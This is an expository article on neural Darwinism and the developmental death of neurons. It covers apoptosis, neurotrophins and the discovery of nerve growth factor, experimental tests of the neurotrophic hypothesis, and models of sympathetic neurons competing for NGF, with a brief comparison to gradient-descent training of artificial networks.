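# Neural Darwinism and the competition of developing neurons for survival

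## Neurons, survival signals and three meanings of selection

Neural Darwinism is the theory that brains develop and learn by selection. In this theory, a growing nervous system first makes many varied cells and connections, then keeps or strengthens some at the expense of the rest. The American biologist Gerald Edelman developed the theory from the late 1970s onward. Older experiments, whose findings are better established than the theory, show that many developing neurons die before the animal matures, some because they lack a chemical signal they need to survive.

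A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals mostly on branching extensions, the dendrites, and sends brief electrical impulses out along a single fibre, the axon. The axon meets another cell at a synapse, where an arriving impulse makes the axon release a chemical that the other cell detects with receptors. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. An axon's target is the tissue or cells it grows to and connects with, which may be a muscle, a gland, a patch of skin or other neurons.

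The main excitatory cells in the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, are pyramidal cells. The inhibitory cells are interneurons, most of which have short local axons. In rodents, an estimated 25–35% of pyramidal cells and up to 40% of interneurons die during development (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Neural cell competition sculpting brain from cradle to grave*).

### Apoptosis and the mouse without Bax

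Most of these cells die by apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death in which a cell uses its own molecular machinery to take itself apart. *Programmed cell death during neuronal development* (Kristiansen and Ham, 2014) traces the steps in sympathetic neurons, which help control organs such as the heart and glands. When the survival signal disappears, the neuron switches on new genes, and a protein called Bax moves to the mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy. *Activity-dependent regulation of the BAX/BCL-2 pathway protects cortical neurons from apoptotic death* (Schroer, Warm and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bax molecules join to form pores in the outer mitochondrial membrane. The protein cytochrome *c* leaks out, which activates caspases, enzymes that cut up the cell's proteins. Drugs that stop a neuron from making new RNA or protein delay its death considerably,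 which is good evidence that the death is an active process.

Necrosis is the disorderly alternative to apoptosis, in which the cell's membrane ruptures. Zhang, Guy and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking apoptosis promotes survival and alters developmental dynamics*, grew human retinal tissue in culture and followed the neurons that would normally send axons to the brain. Between days 60 and 130, 10–59% of these neurons were necrotic, depending on the day, and fewer than 5% were apoptotic. The tissue had no brain to connect to and no blood vessels. A falling count of neurons is therefore not enough to show selection, because the neurons may be dying from lack of oxygen.

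Most developing neurons need Bax to die by apoptosis, so a mouse without the *Bax* gene keeps neurons that it would normally lose. In *Widespread elimination of naturally occurring neuronal death in Bax-deficient mice*, White, Keller-Peck and colleagues (1998) found almost no natural cell death before birth in most clusters of neurons outside the brain and spinal cord, or among the spinal neurons that drive muscles. Cell death was reduced but not eliminated in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and parts of the retina. The nerves they examined, including the optic nerve, had 24–35% more axons than normal. *Susceptibility to Neurodegeneration in a Glaucoma Is Modified by Bax Gene Dosage* later reported a much larger increase in the optic nerve, with about 108,900 axons in adult mice without Bax and 50,500 in normal mice of the same inbred strain. Strain or age might explain the discrepancy, but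 it is a reason not to rely on any single percentage for how many neurons normally die.

Bax-deficient mice are useful because they let researchers separate neuron death from other defects that occur at the same time. Mice that lack a gene called *Egr3* lose about a third of their sympathetic neurons shortly after birth, and the neurons' targets end up poorly supplied with axons. Either the deaths caused the poor wiring or the neurons were wiring up badly anyway. *Egr3 Dependent Sympathetic Target Tissue Innervation in the Absence of Neuron Death* describes crossing these mice with Bax-deficient ones, so that the neurons survived and their wiring could be studied separately. Other researchers delete *Bax* to create a surplus of neurons and see how the extra ones share the space. In *Follicle-innervating Aδ-low threshold mechanoreceptive neurons form receptive fields through homotypic competition*,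 a study of touch neurons that supply hair follicles, the deletion raised the number of one type and left another unchanged, so apoptosis does not set the final number of every kind of neuron.

A rescued neuron may still be unhealthy. Many of the extra axons that White and colleagues counted were abnormally thin. When Zhang and colleagues removed both *BAX* and its relative *BAK* from human retinal tissue, more of the neurons survived, but the tissue produced them later and they matured more slowly. Cultured sympathetic neurons without Bax live for long periods after losing their survival signal, but they shrink.

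### Trophic factors

That shrinkage suggests that the missing signal has two functions. A trophic factor is a molecule, supplied by other cells, that keeps a neuron alive or makes it grow. Researchers have identified about 50 of them, according to Mitrovic, Selakovic and colleagues (2025), *BDNF/proBDNF Interplay in the Mediation of Neuronal Apoptotic Mechanisms in Neurodegenerative Diseases*. The best-studied family, the neurotrophins, includes nerve growth factor (NGF), brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), NT-3 and NT-4. They act on two types of receptor, Trk and p75. The pairings below are from the same paper.

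| Neurotrophin | Main Trk receptor | Weaker Trk partners | Also binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGF | TrkA | | p75 |
| BDNF | TrkB | | p75 |
| NT-3 | TrkC | TrkA, TrkB | p75 |
| NT-4 | TrkB | TrkA | p75 |

Trk receptors mainly promote survival, while the p75 receptor can promote survival or death. On a cell that also carries Trk receptors, p75 can help the cell survive by making those receptors bind neurotrophins more tightly. Without Trk signalling, p75 activity can kill the cell. Cells first make each neurotrophin as a longer precursor and then cut it. The uncut form of BDNF promotes apoptosis by acting through p75 and a partner protein called sortilin, so the same gene can produce both survival and death signals.

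According to the neurotrophic hypothesis, neurons compete for a limited supply of trophic factor from their target, and the losers die. A large target would therefore support more neurons than a small one, without a separate mechanism for counting them. This arrangement seems to extend well beyond vertebrates. Fruit flies have proteins related to the neurotrophins that act through a different set of receptors, the Toll receptors. Alshamsi, Rojo-Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *The neurotrophin DNT-2 via the Toll-2 receptor regulates neuronal survival and morphology*, found that flies without one of these proteins, DNT-2, lost most of the neurons in the developing visual system that carry its receptor, while flies that made too much DNT-2 had too many of these neurons.

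### Death, elimination and weakening

People often run together three quite different things that happen to a developing nervous system.

When a whole neuron dies, it takes every one of its connections with it, for good.

In synapse elimination, some connections disappear but the neurons that made them survive. The standard example comes from the cerebellum, where axons called climbing fibres excite large neurons called Purkinje cells. In a newborn mouse, more than four climbing fibres of about equal strength connect to each Purkinje cell. *The ER/Golgi Protein FNDC3B Facilitates Climbing Fibre to Purkinje Cell Synapse Elimination* describes how one fibre becomes stronger than the others during the first week, spreads along the growing dendrites from about day 9, and is usually the only one left after about day 17.

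A synapse can also stay in place and change in strength. *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity* attributes much of this change to the receiving cell moving receptors into or out of its membrane at the synapse, which can make the synapse stronger or weaker. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* quotes the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that when one neuron repeatedly takes part in firing another, its ability to fire that neuron grows. On its own, this rule favours synapses that are already strong, because they have the most influence on whether the receiving cell fires. Li and colleagues note that other processes have to limit this strengthening.

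Weakening a synapse can lead to its elimination. *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* reports that in mice learning a movement, the dendritic spines (tiny bumps that carry synapses) that disappeared were smaller than average, and small spines usually carry weak synapses. But evidence for one of the three kinds of selection is not evidence for another. Researchers cannot tell how many synapses cells have shed by counting the survivors, or which cells died by recording a stronger synapse.

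### Artificial units and gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a mathematical system loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, the counterpart of a synapse's strength, then adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function. Positive weights excite the unit and negative ones inhibit it. Gradient descent trains the network by measuring the error in its output, working out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moving the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a single unit with one input of 2 and a weight of 0.5 outputs 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so the weight should go up. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8)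 = 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the squared error drops to 1.44. Large networks have many layers and billions of weights. Backpropagation finds all the slopes efficiently by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus.

### Three meanings of selection

The word "selection" can refer to at least three processes, and much of the argument about neural Darwinism depends on which one a writer means.

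Subset selection means keeping some members of an existing population and discarding the rest. A coach does this when choosing eleven of the thirty players at a trial. The team may be much better than the average of the thirty, but all its members were already at the trial.

In differential amplification, some members of a population become stronger relative to others, but none are copied. Similarly, a sound engineer who turns up the singer's microphone and turns down the drums changes the balance between the microphones without adding or removing any.

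Darwinian selection requires more than picking a subset. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* uses the biologist John Maynard Smith's three conditions: the entities must multiply, pass on their traits, and vary. Tomatoes meet these conditions when a gardener saves seed every year from the sweetest ones. After ten years she may well have a tomato sweeter than any in the first crop, because each generation brings new variants for her to choose among. The theorist George Price (1995) distinguished this from picking a subset by noting that offspring "are not subsets of parents but new entities". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, limits on food, nesting sites and the like do the selecting in nature, and without them any population, even one of elephants, would keep growing.

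A single round of subset selection reduces variety, while Darwinian selection can continue for as long as reproduction supplies new variants. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* therefore suggests that "Neural Darwinism" may be a misnomer for a theory in which the brain produces its variants once and then selects among them.

### Four questions for every case

The evidence runs from chick embryos to artificial networks that add and remove units, and the same four questions make the cases comparable.

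If all the neurons in a group were identical and equally well placed, some would still die, but chance would determine which ones, and the loss would favour no trait.

Cell death alone does not show that neurons were competing for something scarce. One good test is whether a handicap matters only when neighbouring cells do not share it. Li and colleagues describe such a case in the cerebellum, where Purkinje cells use a receptor called GluD2 at some of their excitatory synapses. Removing GluD2 from a few scattered cells stunts their dendrites, but removing it from every cell leaves the dendrites looking normal. Winners may also harm losers by sending out a signal rather than by depriving them of a resource, although for synapses *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* still treats such "punishment" signals as a hypothesis.

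In selection, a cell, a synapse or some amount of synaptic strength might be lost or amplified, and one case can involve more than one of these. For example, a climbing fibre first gets stronger relative to competing fibres and then outlasts them.

*Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* uses "unit of selection" only for an entity that can replicate and has hereditary variation. Mature neurons do not divide, so a neuron that survives leaves no offspring. The winning climbing fibre adds synapses as it spreads, but it is not obvious whether these count as copies of the axon's older synapses. The clearest copying happens earlier, when the progenitor cells that give rise to neurons divide. Li and colleagues report that in the mouse forebrain, the most prolific tenth of these cells produce 30–40% of the progeny and the least prolific tenth only 1–2%.

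Whether networks trained by gradient descent lack selection depends on which of the three meanings is used. In standard training no unit dies and nothing reproduces, which rules out two of them. Differential amplification is harder to rule out, because training does raise some weights relative to others, although each weight gets its own correction and can grow without others shrinking. If these networks do lack some form of selection, it is a further question whether that affects their capacity for conscious experience. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on how a system works now has little reason to care how it got that way, but someone who ties it to living cells that have to keep themselves alive has more reason to care.

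## The chick embryo's limb and the discovery of nerve growth factor

The neurotrophic hypothesis came out of a simple operation on chick embryos. A chick's wings and legs start as limb buds, small bumps on the side of the embryo. The motor neurons that will drive a limb's muscles lie inside the spinal cord, and its sensory neurons lie just outside the cord in clusters called ganglia. When an experimenter cuts away a limb bud early enough, the embryo ends up with too few neurons of both kinds on that side. Embryologists had seen this by 1909 but took another forty years to work out why.

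### Recruitment or death

Viktor Hamburger, a German embryologist, learned to transplant pieces of amphibian embryos in Hans Spemann's laboratory at Freiburg. In 1932 he went to the University of Chicago for a year to try the same surgery on chick embryos. According to Oxford University Press' *Victor Hamburger*, Freiburg dismissed him in 1933 as part of "the cleansing of the professions" under the Nazis, and he stayed in the United States.

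*Viktor Hamburger's Study of Central-Peripheral Relations in the Development of Nervous System* describes two conflicting results that Hamburger had to sort out. Elizabeth Shorey had destroyed chick wing buds in 1909 and found fewer motor and sensory neurons. Ten years later, Samuel Detwiler reported that salamanders without forelimb buds lost only sensory neurons. Hamburger repeated the chick operation and got Shorey's result. He often failed to remove the whole bud, which let him compare embryos that had lost different amounts of muscle. The more muscle an embryo had lost, the smaller its motor column (the strip of motor neurons in the cord). Even with no muscle left, the column reached about 40% of its normal size.

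In 1934 Hamburger proposed that the limb recruits neurons. In his account, the spinal cord produces a basic stock of motor neurons on its own, and a signal from the limb, travelling back along the first axons to reach it, makes more cells multiply and become neurons. He had little reason to look for dying cells. Observers had described dying neurons as early as the 1880s, according to *Caspase-3 Mediated Cell Death in the Normal Development of the Mammalian Cerebellum*, but hardly anyone took notice. Jacobson (1991), in *Neuronal Death and Neurotrophic Factors*, blamed this neglect on the belief that development progresses steadily from less to more organised, which left no room for an embryo that destroys cells it has built.

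Rita Levi-Montalcini thought the missing neurons had died. During the Second World War she set up a laboratory in her home in Italy with little more than an incubator, a microscope and a microtome for slicing tissue, according to Oxford University Press' *Neural Crest Cells and Axonal Specificity*. She and Giuseppe Levi stained chick embryos with silver and saw cells degenerating in the sensory ganglia that had lost their target. They concluded that these neurons had formed normally and then died.

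Both explanations predict that an embryo without a limb will end up short of neurons. If the limb recruits neurons, the embryo should never have the full number, whereas if the limb keeps neurons alive, the number should rise and then fall. Hamburger read the Italian papers in 1946 and invited Levi-Montalcini to St. Louis, where she arrived the next year. She removed limb buds from embryos 36–48 hours old and counted neurons every day for six days. The counts fell in the operated embryos and, less steeply, in unoperated ones. In their joint 1949 paper, Hamburger gave up the recruitment explanation, and the two argued that the limb maintains neurons that would otherwise die.

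The untouched embryos showed that the operation exaggerates a loss that happens in every chick. Hamburger (1975), in *Cell death in the development of the lateral motor column*, later measured that loss among the motor neurons that supply the leg. He counted cells in 68 embryos and hatchlings and corrected for nuclei he might have counted twice. The column peaked at just over 17,000 neurons around day 6, then shrank to about 10,300, or about 60% of the peak, by day 9 or 10 and stayed there until at least five days after hatching. In 7- and 8-day embryos, at least 5–6% of the cells were visibly degenerating at any one moment. Because a dying cell stays visible only briefly, that is enough to explain the whole decline.

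The surgery itself might kill some of the neurons, so Lanser, Carrington and Fallon used a mutant strain of chick that never grows limbs. Only 10% of the motor neurons in the mutant's limb column survived, about the same as after surgery. When they gave mutant embryos a normal limb bud, more than 40% survived.

### From a tumour to a protein

By 1949 Hamburger and Levi-Montalcini knew that the limb kept neurons alive but did not know how. The first clue came from Elmer Bueker, a former student of Hamburger's, who had put pieces of a mouse tumour, sarcoma 180, into the body wall of three-day chick embryos. Sensory but not motor axons grew into the tumour, and the nearby sensory ganglia became slightly larger. Bueker thought that a fast-growing tumour was simply a good place for sensory axons to grow.

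In her Nobel lecture, *The Nerve Growth Factor*, Levi-Montalcini (1986) described what she and Hamburger saw when they repeated the experiment. Enormous numbers of sympathetic axons also invaded the tumour, but they formed no synapses on its cells. Sympathetic ganglia, including some far from the tumour, grew to about six times their normal size. Axons crowded into organs that normally have few or none at that age, and even grew into veins and blocked them. Bueker's explanation could not account for changes so far from the graft, so they suspected that the tumour was releasing a substance that spread through the embryo. They tested this by placing tumours on a membrane outside the embryo, connected to it only by the bloodstream. The effects were the same, so the axons did not need to touch the tumour.

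Dried tumour and tumour extracts had no effect, however, and testing samples in whole embryos was slow. In September 1952 Levi-Montalcini carried two tumour-bearing mice in her handbag on a flight to Rio de Janeiro, where a friend ran a tissue culture laboratory. She placed ganglia from 8-day chick embryos close to bits of tumour but not touching them. Within a day a dense halo of fibres had grown out of each ganglion, thickest on the side facing the tumour. The fibres grew without a bloodstream, a limb or the rest of the embryo, so researchers could now test a sample overnight. Normal mouse tissue produced a halo too, though a weaker one, which discouraged her at the time. She later thought they should have realised from this that healthy tissue also makes the factor.

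The biochemist Stanley Cohen extracted an active fraction from the tumours that contained both protein and nucleic acid. To find out which was active, he added a little snake venom, which contains an enzyme that breaks down nucleic acids. If the active ingredient was a nucleic acid, the halo of nerve fibres would vanish. But the halo became denser, and venom alone also produced one. Six micrograms of venom had about the same effect as 15,000 micrograms of ground-up tumour. Cohen purified a protein from the venom and injected it into chick embryos for a few days. This reproduced all the tumours' effects, so the effects did not depend on cancer. He then tried the salivary glands of mice, which correspond to a snake's venom glands, and found that they were an even richer source of the protein, nerve growth factor.

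Other biologists were slow to take an interest in NGF, because a protein from tumours, venom and saliva that made nerves grow into veins did not look like part of normal development. They became more interested after Levi-Montalcini and her colleagues injected newborn mice with small daily doses of an antiserum to salivary NGF, which had abolished the halo in culture. After a month the sympathetic ganglia had almost disappeared, although the animals were otherwise healthy. The same treatment did much less harm to adults. Newborn mice therefore seemed to need the NGF in their own bodies, unless the antibodies were attacking the neurons directly, which most researchers at first thought more likely.

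Further experiments made it unlikely that the antiserum itself had killed the neurons. Sensory and sympathetic neurons from chick embryos died in a dish without any antiserum unless they got a few billionths of a gram of NGF every day. In newborn rodents, cutting the axons of a sympathetic ganglion killed about 90% of its immature neurons, but NGF injections prevented these deaths. Researchers also labeled NGF and followed it from the axon tips to the cell bodies. The signal that Hamburger had imagined in 1934 did travel along axons from the target, but it kept neurons alive instead of making new ones. Levi-Montalcini and Cohen shared the Nobel Prize in 1986, but Hamburger was not included.

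### Four claims and their tests

The neurotrophic hypothesis is easier to test as four separate claims.

1. The embryo makes more neurons than it will keep.
2. The target provides too little trophic factor to keep them all alive.
3. Neurons compete for it, so each one that survives lowers the chances of the others.
4. As a result, the number of survivors matches the size of the target.

Hamburger's counts establish overproduction, at least for the chick's leg. The other three claims are harder to test, because a neuron might need its target even if there is always enough target for every neuron, just as people in a room all need oxygen but do not normally compete for it.

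Removing a limb therefore shows only that neurons need it. To show that supply is limited, an experimenter has to add tissue and save neurons that would have died. Hamburger and Margaret Hollyday did this in 1976 by grafting extra limb buds onto chick embryos, and more motor neurons survived. But extra limbs save at most about a quarter of the doomed motor neurons in chicks and 7% in frogs. *Modeling Activity and Target-Dependent Developmental Cell Death of Mouse Retinal Ganglion Cells* describes a cleaner version of the experiment in culture, with pieces of mouse retina facing slices of the brain region that the retina's axons normally reach. Doubling the number of slices reduced the loss of retinal neurons after twelve days, and quadrupling it reduced the loss further.

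Levi-Montalcini reported that added NGF rescued neurons whose axons had been cut or poisoned. These rescues show that NGF can stand in for a lost target, but not that a healthy target provides too little of it. *Selective regulation of nerve growth factor expression in developing cutaneous tissue* points to more direct evidence that changing how much NGF is available during normal development changes how many NGF-dependent neurons survive. The relevant factor for motor neurons is BDNF, which can save them from natural death in living embryos, according to Oxford University Press' *Differential Survival after Innervation*.

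Competition can be tested directly by removing some of the neurons and leaving their target intact. Cynthia Lance-Jones and Lynn Landmesser did this for chick motor neurons in 1980. *Structural Changes In Intercostal Motoneurones* lists their result among the rescues, meaning that some neurons that would otherwise have died survived when fewer shared the target. This is probably the best evidence for competition in the chick, since the muscles were the same and only the number of neurons had changed. It does not show what the neurons were competing for. Hamburger had left that open in 1975, when he thought it might be either a trophic substance or places to make contact on the muscle fibres.

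### Does the limb set the number?

A. H. Lamb tested the fourth claim in 1980 on *Xenopus* frogs, which lose between half and three-quarters of their limb motor neurons as the legs begin to move. Well before the neurons began to die, he forced both sides of the spinal cord to send their axons into a single hind leg. If a leg can support only a limited number of motor neurons, about as many should have survived from both sides combined as normally survive on one. Instead, up to twice as many survived. Lamb concluded that the leg does not limit the number of survivors and that the hypothesis was wrong, at least for motor neurons. He thought it more likely that the frog gets rid of neurons that have connected to the wrong part of the leg, or that something within the spinal cord sets the number.

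His result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a leg makes a fixed amount of trophic factor, just enough for the usual number of neurons. The neurons still need a leg, because removing the limb bud kills nearly all of a frog's motor neurons. But the amount of trophic factor may not be fixed. *Selective regulation of nerve growth factor expression in developing cutaneous tissue* notes that the theory assumes a target makes its trophic factor regardless of how many axons arrive, and reports that early sensory axons influence how much NGF developing skin produces. If a frog's leg muscles respond in a similar way, a doubly supplied leg might support twice as many neurons. That would not rescue the original idea, though, because a supply that grows with demand is a poor way to match neurons to a target.

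Tanaka and Landmesser (1986), in *Cell death of lumbosacral motoneurons in chick, quail, and chick-quail chimera embryos*, found much better support for matching in birds. They swapped leg buds between chicks and quail, whose legs differ in size, and counted both motor neurons and myotubes, the young muscle fibres. A quail with a chick's leg kept no extra motor neurons, and a chick with a quail's leg lost some but still had more than a quail. Differences in myotube numbers could explain both results. Chicks develop more slowly, so a chick leg on a quail was still immature when the quail's neurons began to die, and it had fewer myotubes than the quail's own leg on the other side. A quail leg on a chick was more mature when the chick's neurons began to die, and it had more myotubes than usual. Across normal chicks, normal quail and both kinds of mixed embryo, the number of surviving motor neurons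 had a correlation of 0.996 with the number of myotubes.

That figure is less impressive than it looks because the comparison included only four kinds of embryo, but the link also held during normal development in both species. Tanaka and Landmesser proposed that axons can take up the trophic factor only at synapses, and that the number of myotubes limits how many synapses can form. This would combine Hamburger's two possibilities, since the neurons would compete for contact sites in order to get the trophic factor. It could also offer another explanation for Lamb's frogs, if a frog's leg normally has sites to spare. Tanaka and Landmesser acknowledged that they never managed to save a neuron, so they could not rule out that some motor neurons die for reasons unrelated to competition in the leg.

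### Paralysed embryos

The largest rescue of motor neurons came from paralysing the embryo, without directly changing the number of neurons or the size of the limb. An axon normally makes a muscle contract by releasing acetylcholine, which binds to receptors on the muscle. Curare and some snake toxins cause paralysis by blocking those receptors. *Cell death of motoneurons in the chick embryo spinal cord. V* (Oppenheim, 1981) summarises work in which Oppenheim's laboratory treated chick embryos with such drugs between days 5 and 10. Far fewer motor neurons died, and the survivors continued to develop and connected to muscles.

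In one series, the number of motor neurons in the leg column of untreated embryos fell from 22,500 on day 5.5 to 13,500 on day 10. Embryos given a paralysing cobra toxin still had about 21,000. Treatment that began after day 12 had no effect, so the drugs did not make the embryo produce new neurons late in development. When the experimenters stopped the drug and let the embryos move again, the extra neurons died, and by days 16–18 the count was below normal. If they kept the embryos partly paralysed, most of the extra neurons survived, in some cases until hatching, when the embryos died because they could not breathe.

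None of the four claims predicts this. To explain it, a defender has to add that inactive muscles release more trophic factor than active ones or make it easier to reach. Some evidence supports easier access. Axons branch more inside paralysed muscles, and *Inhibition of Electrical Activity by Retroviral Infection with Kir2.1 Transgenes* cites the suggestion that these extra branches collect more of the factor.

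A later result makes the paralysis itself look less important. Hory-Lee and Frank (1995), in *The nicotinic blocking agents d-tubocurare and alpha-bungarotoxin save motoneurons*, found that curare and a snake toxin saved motor neurons even without blocking transmission from nerve to muscle. Neurons have acetylcholine receptors of their own, and the drugs may act on those. Botulinum toxin, which stops axons from releasing acetylcholine rather than binding receptors, saves motor neurons about equally well. This fits either explanation, because the toxin might also reduce the acetylcholine that reaches the neurons' own receptors.

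The Kir2.1 experiments tried to silence neurons without drugs. They used a virus to give chick embryos the gene for a channel that makes neurons harder to excite. On day 10, the silenced embryos had about 25,100 motor neurons, compared with 17,900 in embryos that received the virus without the channel. The 40% difference was not statistically significant, but it is much too large to dismiss as no effect, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether silencing saves motor neurons.

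### Neurons outside the pattern

Other cases fit the hypothesis badly because the timing is wrong or the neurons get trophic support from somewhere other than their target. Yaginuma, Tomita and colleagues (1996), in *A Novel Type of Programmed Neuronal Death in the Cervical Spinal Cord*, described a wave of apoptosis in the chick's neck between days 4 and 5. The dying cells appear to be motor neurons that have already sent out axons, but they die well before the main loss that Hamburger counted in the leg column. Some sensory neurons also respond to trophic factor too early for the theory. *Physiology of the neurotrophins* (1996) concludes that NT-3 acts on neurons well before their axons reach a target.

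Motor neurons also depend on the neurons that send signals to them. In *Cell death of motoneurons in the chick embryo spinal cord. IX*, Okado and Oppenheim (1984) cut the spinal cord of two-day embryos above the leg region, so that axons from the brain and upper cord could not reach the leg's motor neurons. Motor neurons died even though the legs were still there. In the striatum, a region deep in the brain, the usual direction of support, from target to incoming neuron, is reversed. *BDNF signaling and survival of striatal neurons* argues that young neurons there survive on neurotrophin that arriving axons bring from the midbrain, so the incoming neurons influence the size of their target.

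*The neurotrophic factor concept* (Korsching, 1993) re-examined the original idea after biologists had greatly extended it. They expected each target area to make its own messenger, independently of the others, for a restricted type of neuron. Korsching called this a modular way to build a nervous system, and thought that experiments widely supported the idea of many target-derived messengers. The independence is harder to defend, because NT-3 also binds weakly to the receptors for NGF and BDNF, and because motor neurons and striatal neurons get support from their inputs. *Neuronal cell death, nerve growth factor and neurotrophic models* (Bennett, Gibson and Lemon, 2002) compared models in which neurons draw on several sources of growth factor, and preferred a "social-control" model as the simplest that fits the numbers. Li and colleagues still describe competition for target-derived factors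 as well established, and that seems right for sympathetic and sensory neurons. It describes motor neurons less well, and in much of the brain such competition is at best one influence among several.

### Which neurons die

Matching depends on how many neurons die, not which ones. Hamburger's counts could not show whether the survivors differed from the neurons that died. If they did not, the chick's limb is a case of competition without selection for any trait. Lamb suggested that the dying neurons had connected to the wrong muscles, in which case the competition would select for correct wiring.

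*Neuromuscular development in the absence of programmed cell death* reports that in mice whose surplus motor neurons were kept alive, cell bodies and axons were smaller than normal and many axons failed to form working synapses on muscle. These neurons may have been weaker from the start, or they may have stayed small because they got too little trophic factor. Counting survivors cannot distinguish between these explanations. *A cell fitness selection model for neuronal survival during development* describes the accepted view that neurons compete to survive and that chance largely determines which ones do. Later studies of sympathetic neurons suggested how feedback could amplify small chance differences until some neurons lived and others died, and studies of sensory neurons suggested that some are more likely to survive from the start.

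The chick's limb loses whole neurons, and the survivors don't copy themselves. This is at most subset selection, because the 10,300 motor neurons that remain were all among the 17,000 the embryo had on day 6.

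## Sympathetic neurons competing for nerve growth factor

Much of what biologists know about competition for NGF comes from the superior cervical ganglion, a cluster of sympathetic neurons high in the neck. Kristiansen and Ham report that a third of its neurons die in the first two weeks after birth, while their targets produce limited amounts of NGF. Newborn rodents given extra NGF end up with more of these neurons, and mice without the gene for NGF or for its receptor TrkA have fewer.

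A shortage of NGF does not explain why some neurons die and others live. If similar neurons shared the NGF equally, each should get slightly too little, and they should either all survive or all die. Some process must turn a nearly equal division of NGF into a very unequal one. In *A Model for Neuronal Competition During Development*, Deppmann, Mihalas and colleagues (2008) proposed that NGF itself does this by making the neurons that get it better at using more. They combined experiments on mouse and rat neurons with a computer simulation.

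### Feedback within the ganglion

NGF from the target binds to TrkA receptors at the tip of an axon. The axon takes in the NGF and its receptor together, in a small membrane bubble called an endosome, and carries them back to the cell body. There the signal makes the neuron produce more TrkA and makes later TrkA signals last longer. Deppmann and colleagues call this sensitisation. A neuron that has already taken in some NGF responds more strongly to further NGF, which gives it an advantage over neurons that have taken in little.

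Donnelly and Pierchala (2020) note in *Plasma membrane localization of the GFL receptor components* that TrkA stays active for hours after NGF is gone in mature sympathetic neurons, but quickly loses its activity in immature ones.

According to Deppmann and colleagues, neurons well supplied with NGF also harm their neighbours. NGF makes them release BDNF and NT-4, which bind to p75 on nearby neurons. These sympathetic neurons lack TrkB, so BDNF can kill them. The neurons that release it also have p75, but they survive because a strong TrkA signal suppresses the death signal from p75. A neuron with a weak TrkA signal has little protection.

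The model therefore contains two kinds of competition, which *Quantitative assessment of computational models for retinotopic map formation* calls consumptive and interference competition. In consumptive competition, rivals use up a shared supply. In interference competition, they can also act on each other directly, for example when one neuron releases a substance that kills another.

### A two-neuron illustration

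A toy example, which does not use the equations from the 2008 paper, shows how feedback can separate two neurons that start out almost equal. Suppose two neurons share a fixed supply of NGF, and the first starts with 51% and the second with 49%. If each neuron's uptake in the next round is proportional to its current share, the split stays at 51% and 49% in every round.

Now suppose that uptake is proportional to the square of the current share. In the first round the two neurons take up NGF in the ratio 0.51² to 0.49², or 0.2601 to 0.2401. The second neuron's new share is 0.2401 / (0.2601 + 0.2401), which is 48.0%. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

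| Round | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 6 | 92.8% | 7.2% |

For the first few rounds, the winning neuron's lead is hardly noticeable. The size of its head start also has surprisingly little effect on the outcome. If the neurons start at 50.1% and 49.9%, the second still drops below 2% after ten rounds.

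The signal grows with the square of the amount of NGF because two effects multiply. If a neuron with twice as much NGF makes twice as many receptors, and each receptor signals for twice as long, its total signal is four times as strong. With only one of those effects, the signal doubles and the neurons' shares don't change.

### A simulation of 100 neurons

Deppmann and colleagues simulated 100 neurons, using one equation for each neuron's signalling and another for the supply of NGF. A neuron died when its signalling dropped to 10% of the maximum. Competition appeared only when both the level of receptors and the duration of their signals depended on NGF.

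Adding the death signal made elimination more than ten times faster. In the simulation, sensitisation can separate winners from losers without neurons killing each other, but it does so slowly. The speed matters because a real ganglion has only a couple of weeks to lose its surplus neurons.

The simulation is good evidence that these feedback loops could separate a population of similar cells. Experiments are needed to show whether they do so in an animal, and the model makes some large simplifications. For example, its 10% threshold stands in for a process that takes real neurons a day or more.

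### How a neuron dies without NGF

Cultured sympathetic neurons die over two to three days after researchers remove NGF. Kristiansen and Ham describe the steps that lead to their death. Two signalling pathways that promote survival become less active. One relies on the enzyme Akt, which normally inhibits FOXO3a, a protein that can switch on genes for cell death. Meanwhile, enzymes called JNKs become more active and switch on some of the same genes through another protein, c-Jun.

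The death programme also has feedback loops. In one, c-Jun switches on its own gene, which strengthens the response. In another, c-Jun switches on *mkp1*, which makes an enzyme that weakens JNK activity. Newborn mice without *mkp1* have more dying neurons in the ganglion.

Among the genes for cell death, *bim* and *puma* seem to matter most, since deleting either one delays death considerably. Their proteins disable the protective protein Bcl-2 and may also activate Bax directly. Bax lets cytochrome *c* out of the mitochondria. The cytochrome then joins with the protein Apaf-1 to activate caspase-9, which activates caspase-3.

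A neuron supplied with NGF is protected even at this late stage, because a protein called XIAP blocks the caspases. Researchers can inject cytochrome *c* into such a neuron without killing it. After several hours without NGF, the amount of XIAP falls, and the same injection kills the cell.

Most neurons can still recover during the first part of this process. Drugs that block the production of RNA or protein save half of them if given about 16 hours after NGF disappears. Returning NGF at about 22 hours also saves half. Sympathetic neurons can recover even after their mitochondria release cytochrome *c*, since they can refill the mitochondria with it. Neurons that lack Apaf-1, caspase-9 or caspase-3 recover and live for a long time once NGF returns.

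A neuron can also lose part of its axon without dying. In cultures that keep axon tips and cell bodies in separate compartments, removing NGF from the tips made the axons degenerate, but XIAP protected the cell bodies. A neuron that gets too little NGF in one place may therefore lose only its connections there.

After four weeks in culture, sympathetic neurons no longer need NGF to survive, although removing it still activates the JNK pathway. By then they make very little Apaf-1. A small RNA called miR-29, which increases from about the thirteenth day after birth, also reduces production of Bim, Puma and two related proteins. Competition for NGF can therefore kill neurons only during a limited period.

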